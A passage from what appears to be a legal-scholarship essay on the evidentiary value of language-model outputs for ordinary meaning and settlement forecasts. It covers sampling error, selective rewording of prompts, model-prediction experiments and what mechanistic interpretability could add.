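Chief Justice John Roberts suggested in oral argument that the most useful way to settle ordinary meaning would be to poll 100 ordinary speakers. Such a poll has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Running a model 1,000 times gives a smaller margin, but only for how that model responds to that prompt. Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert compare these repeated runs to asking one person the same question over and over.

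A lawyer can also keep rewording the question until the answer is favorable. If a fifth of reasonable wordings produce the desired answer, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries ten has a chance of

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 percent

of getting it at least once. Presenting that answer alone would mislead the court even if the transcript was genuine.

A lawyer who wants to use such evidence should choose the questions in advance, vary the wording and the order of the options, use several models, and report every result, including the noncommittal ones. The lawyer should also test the same procedure on similar words for which survey results exist. If enough money is at stake, surveying people directly makes more sense.

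A mechanistic account would strengthen this evidence only if it showed that, across different wordings, the answer depended on patterns in how people use "landscaping" and not on the tone of the question or the order of the options. Someone would also need evidence from outside the model to show that those patterns represent the right speakers, such as people who bought this kind of insurance when Snell did.

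A mechanistic account could more easily show that a model's answer is weak or unnecessary evidence. If researchers found that the model's "yes" came from a memorized dictionary definition, the lawyer should cite the dictionary, which the judge can read.

### A forecast behind advice to settle

A client deciding whether to settle needs a forecast. Suppose the client would receive $1 million by winning, and the other side offers $500,000. Leaving aside legal costs and the client's attitude to risk, a 60 percent chance of winning makes the claim worth $600,000, so the client should refuse. At 40 percent it is worth $400,000, and the client should accept. A lawyer can list the strengths and weaknesses of the case, but the list won't show why the chance is 60 percent rather than 40. If the 60 percent came from a model, the advice depends on how good the model's forecasts are.

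Unikowsky's experiment is a weak test of that. Claude reached the same result as the Supreme Court in 27 of 37 cases, or 73 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 57 to 85 percent. The Court also reverses most of the decisions it reviews, so always predicting reversal would do fairly well. Unikowsky often found Claude's analysis more persuasive than the Court's, but a client deciding whether to settle needs to know how the court will rule. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme found that commercial models with a reasoning step sometimes named a different winner when given the same case and prompt again.

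A firm can record a model's forecasts before the outcomes are known and later check whether clients won about 60 percent of the cases that the model rated at 60 percent. Even 100 such cases would leave a margin of error of about ten points, and few firms have that many comparable cases. For a single case, the lawyer can rerun the forecast, swap the parties' names and restate the facts from the other side's point of view. If the forecast moves between 45 and 70 percent, it is too unstable to settle whether the client should take the $500,000. The lawyer should give the client that range along with the lawyer's own reasons. Formal Opinion 512 calls for telling clients when AI output will influence a decision this significant.

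A mechanistic account would have to show which factors the forecast depended on and how much it would change if they did. Simple tests can already reveal some of this, as the experiment with Jennie and Mark did. The account would be most valuable where the model's track record no longer applies, such as when a claim arises under a statute passed last year. If researchers could show that the forecast relied mainly on outcomes under the old statute, the lawyer would have good reason to discount the 60 percent before courts had decided any cases under the new one.
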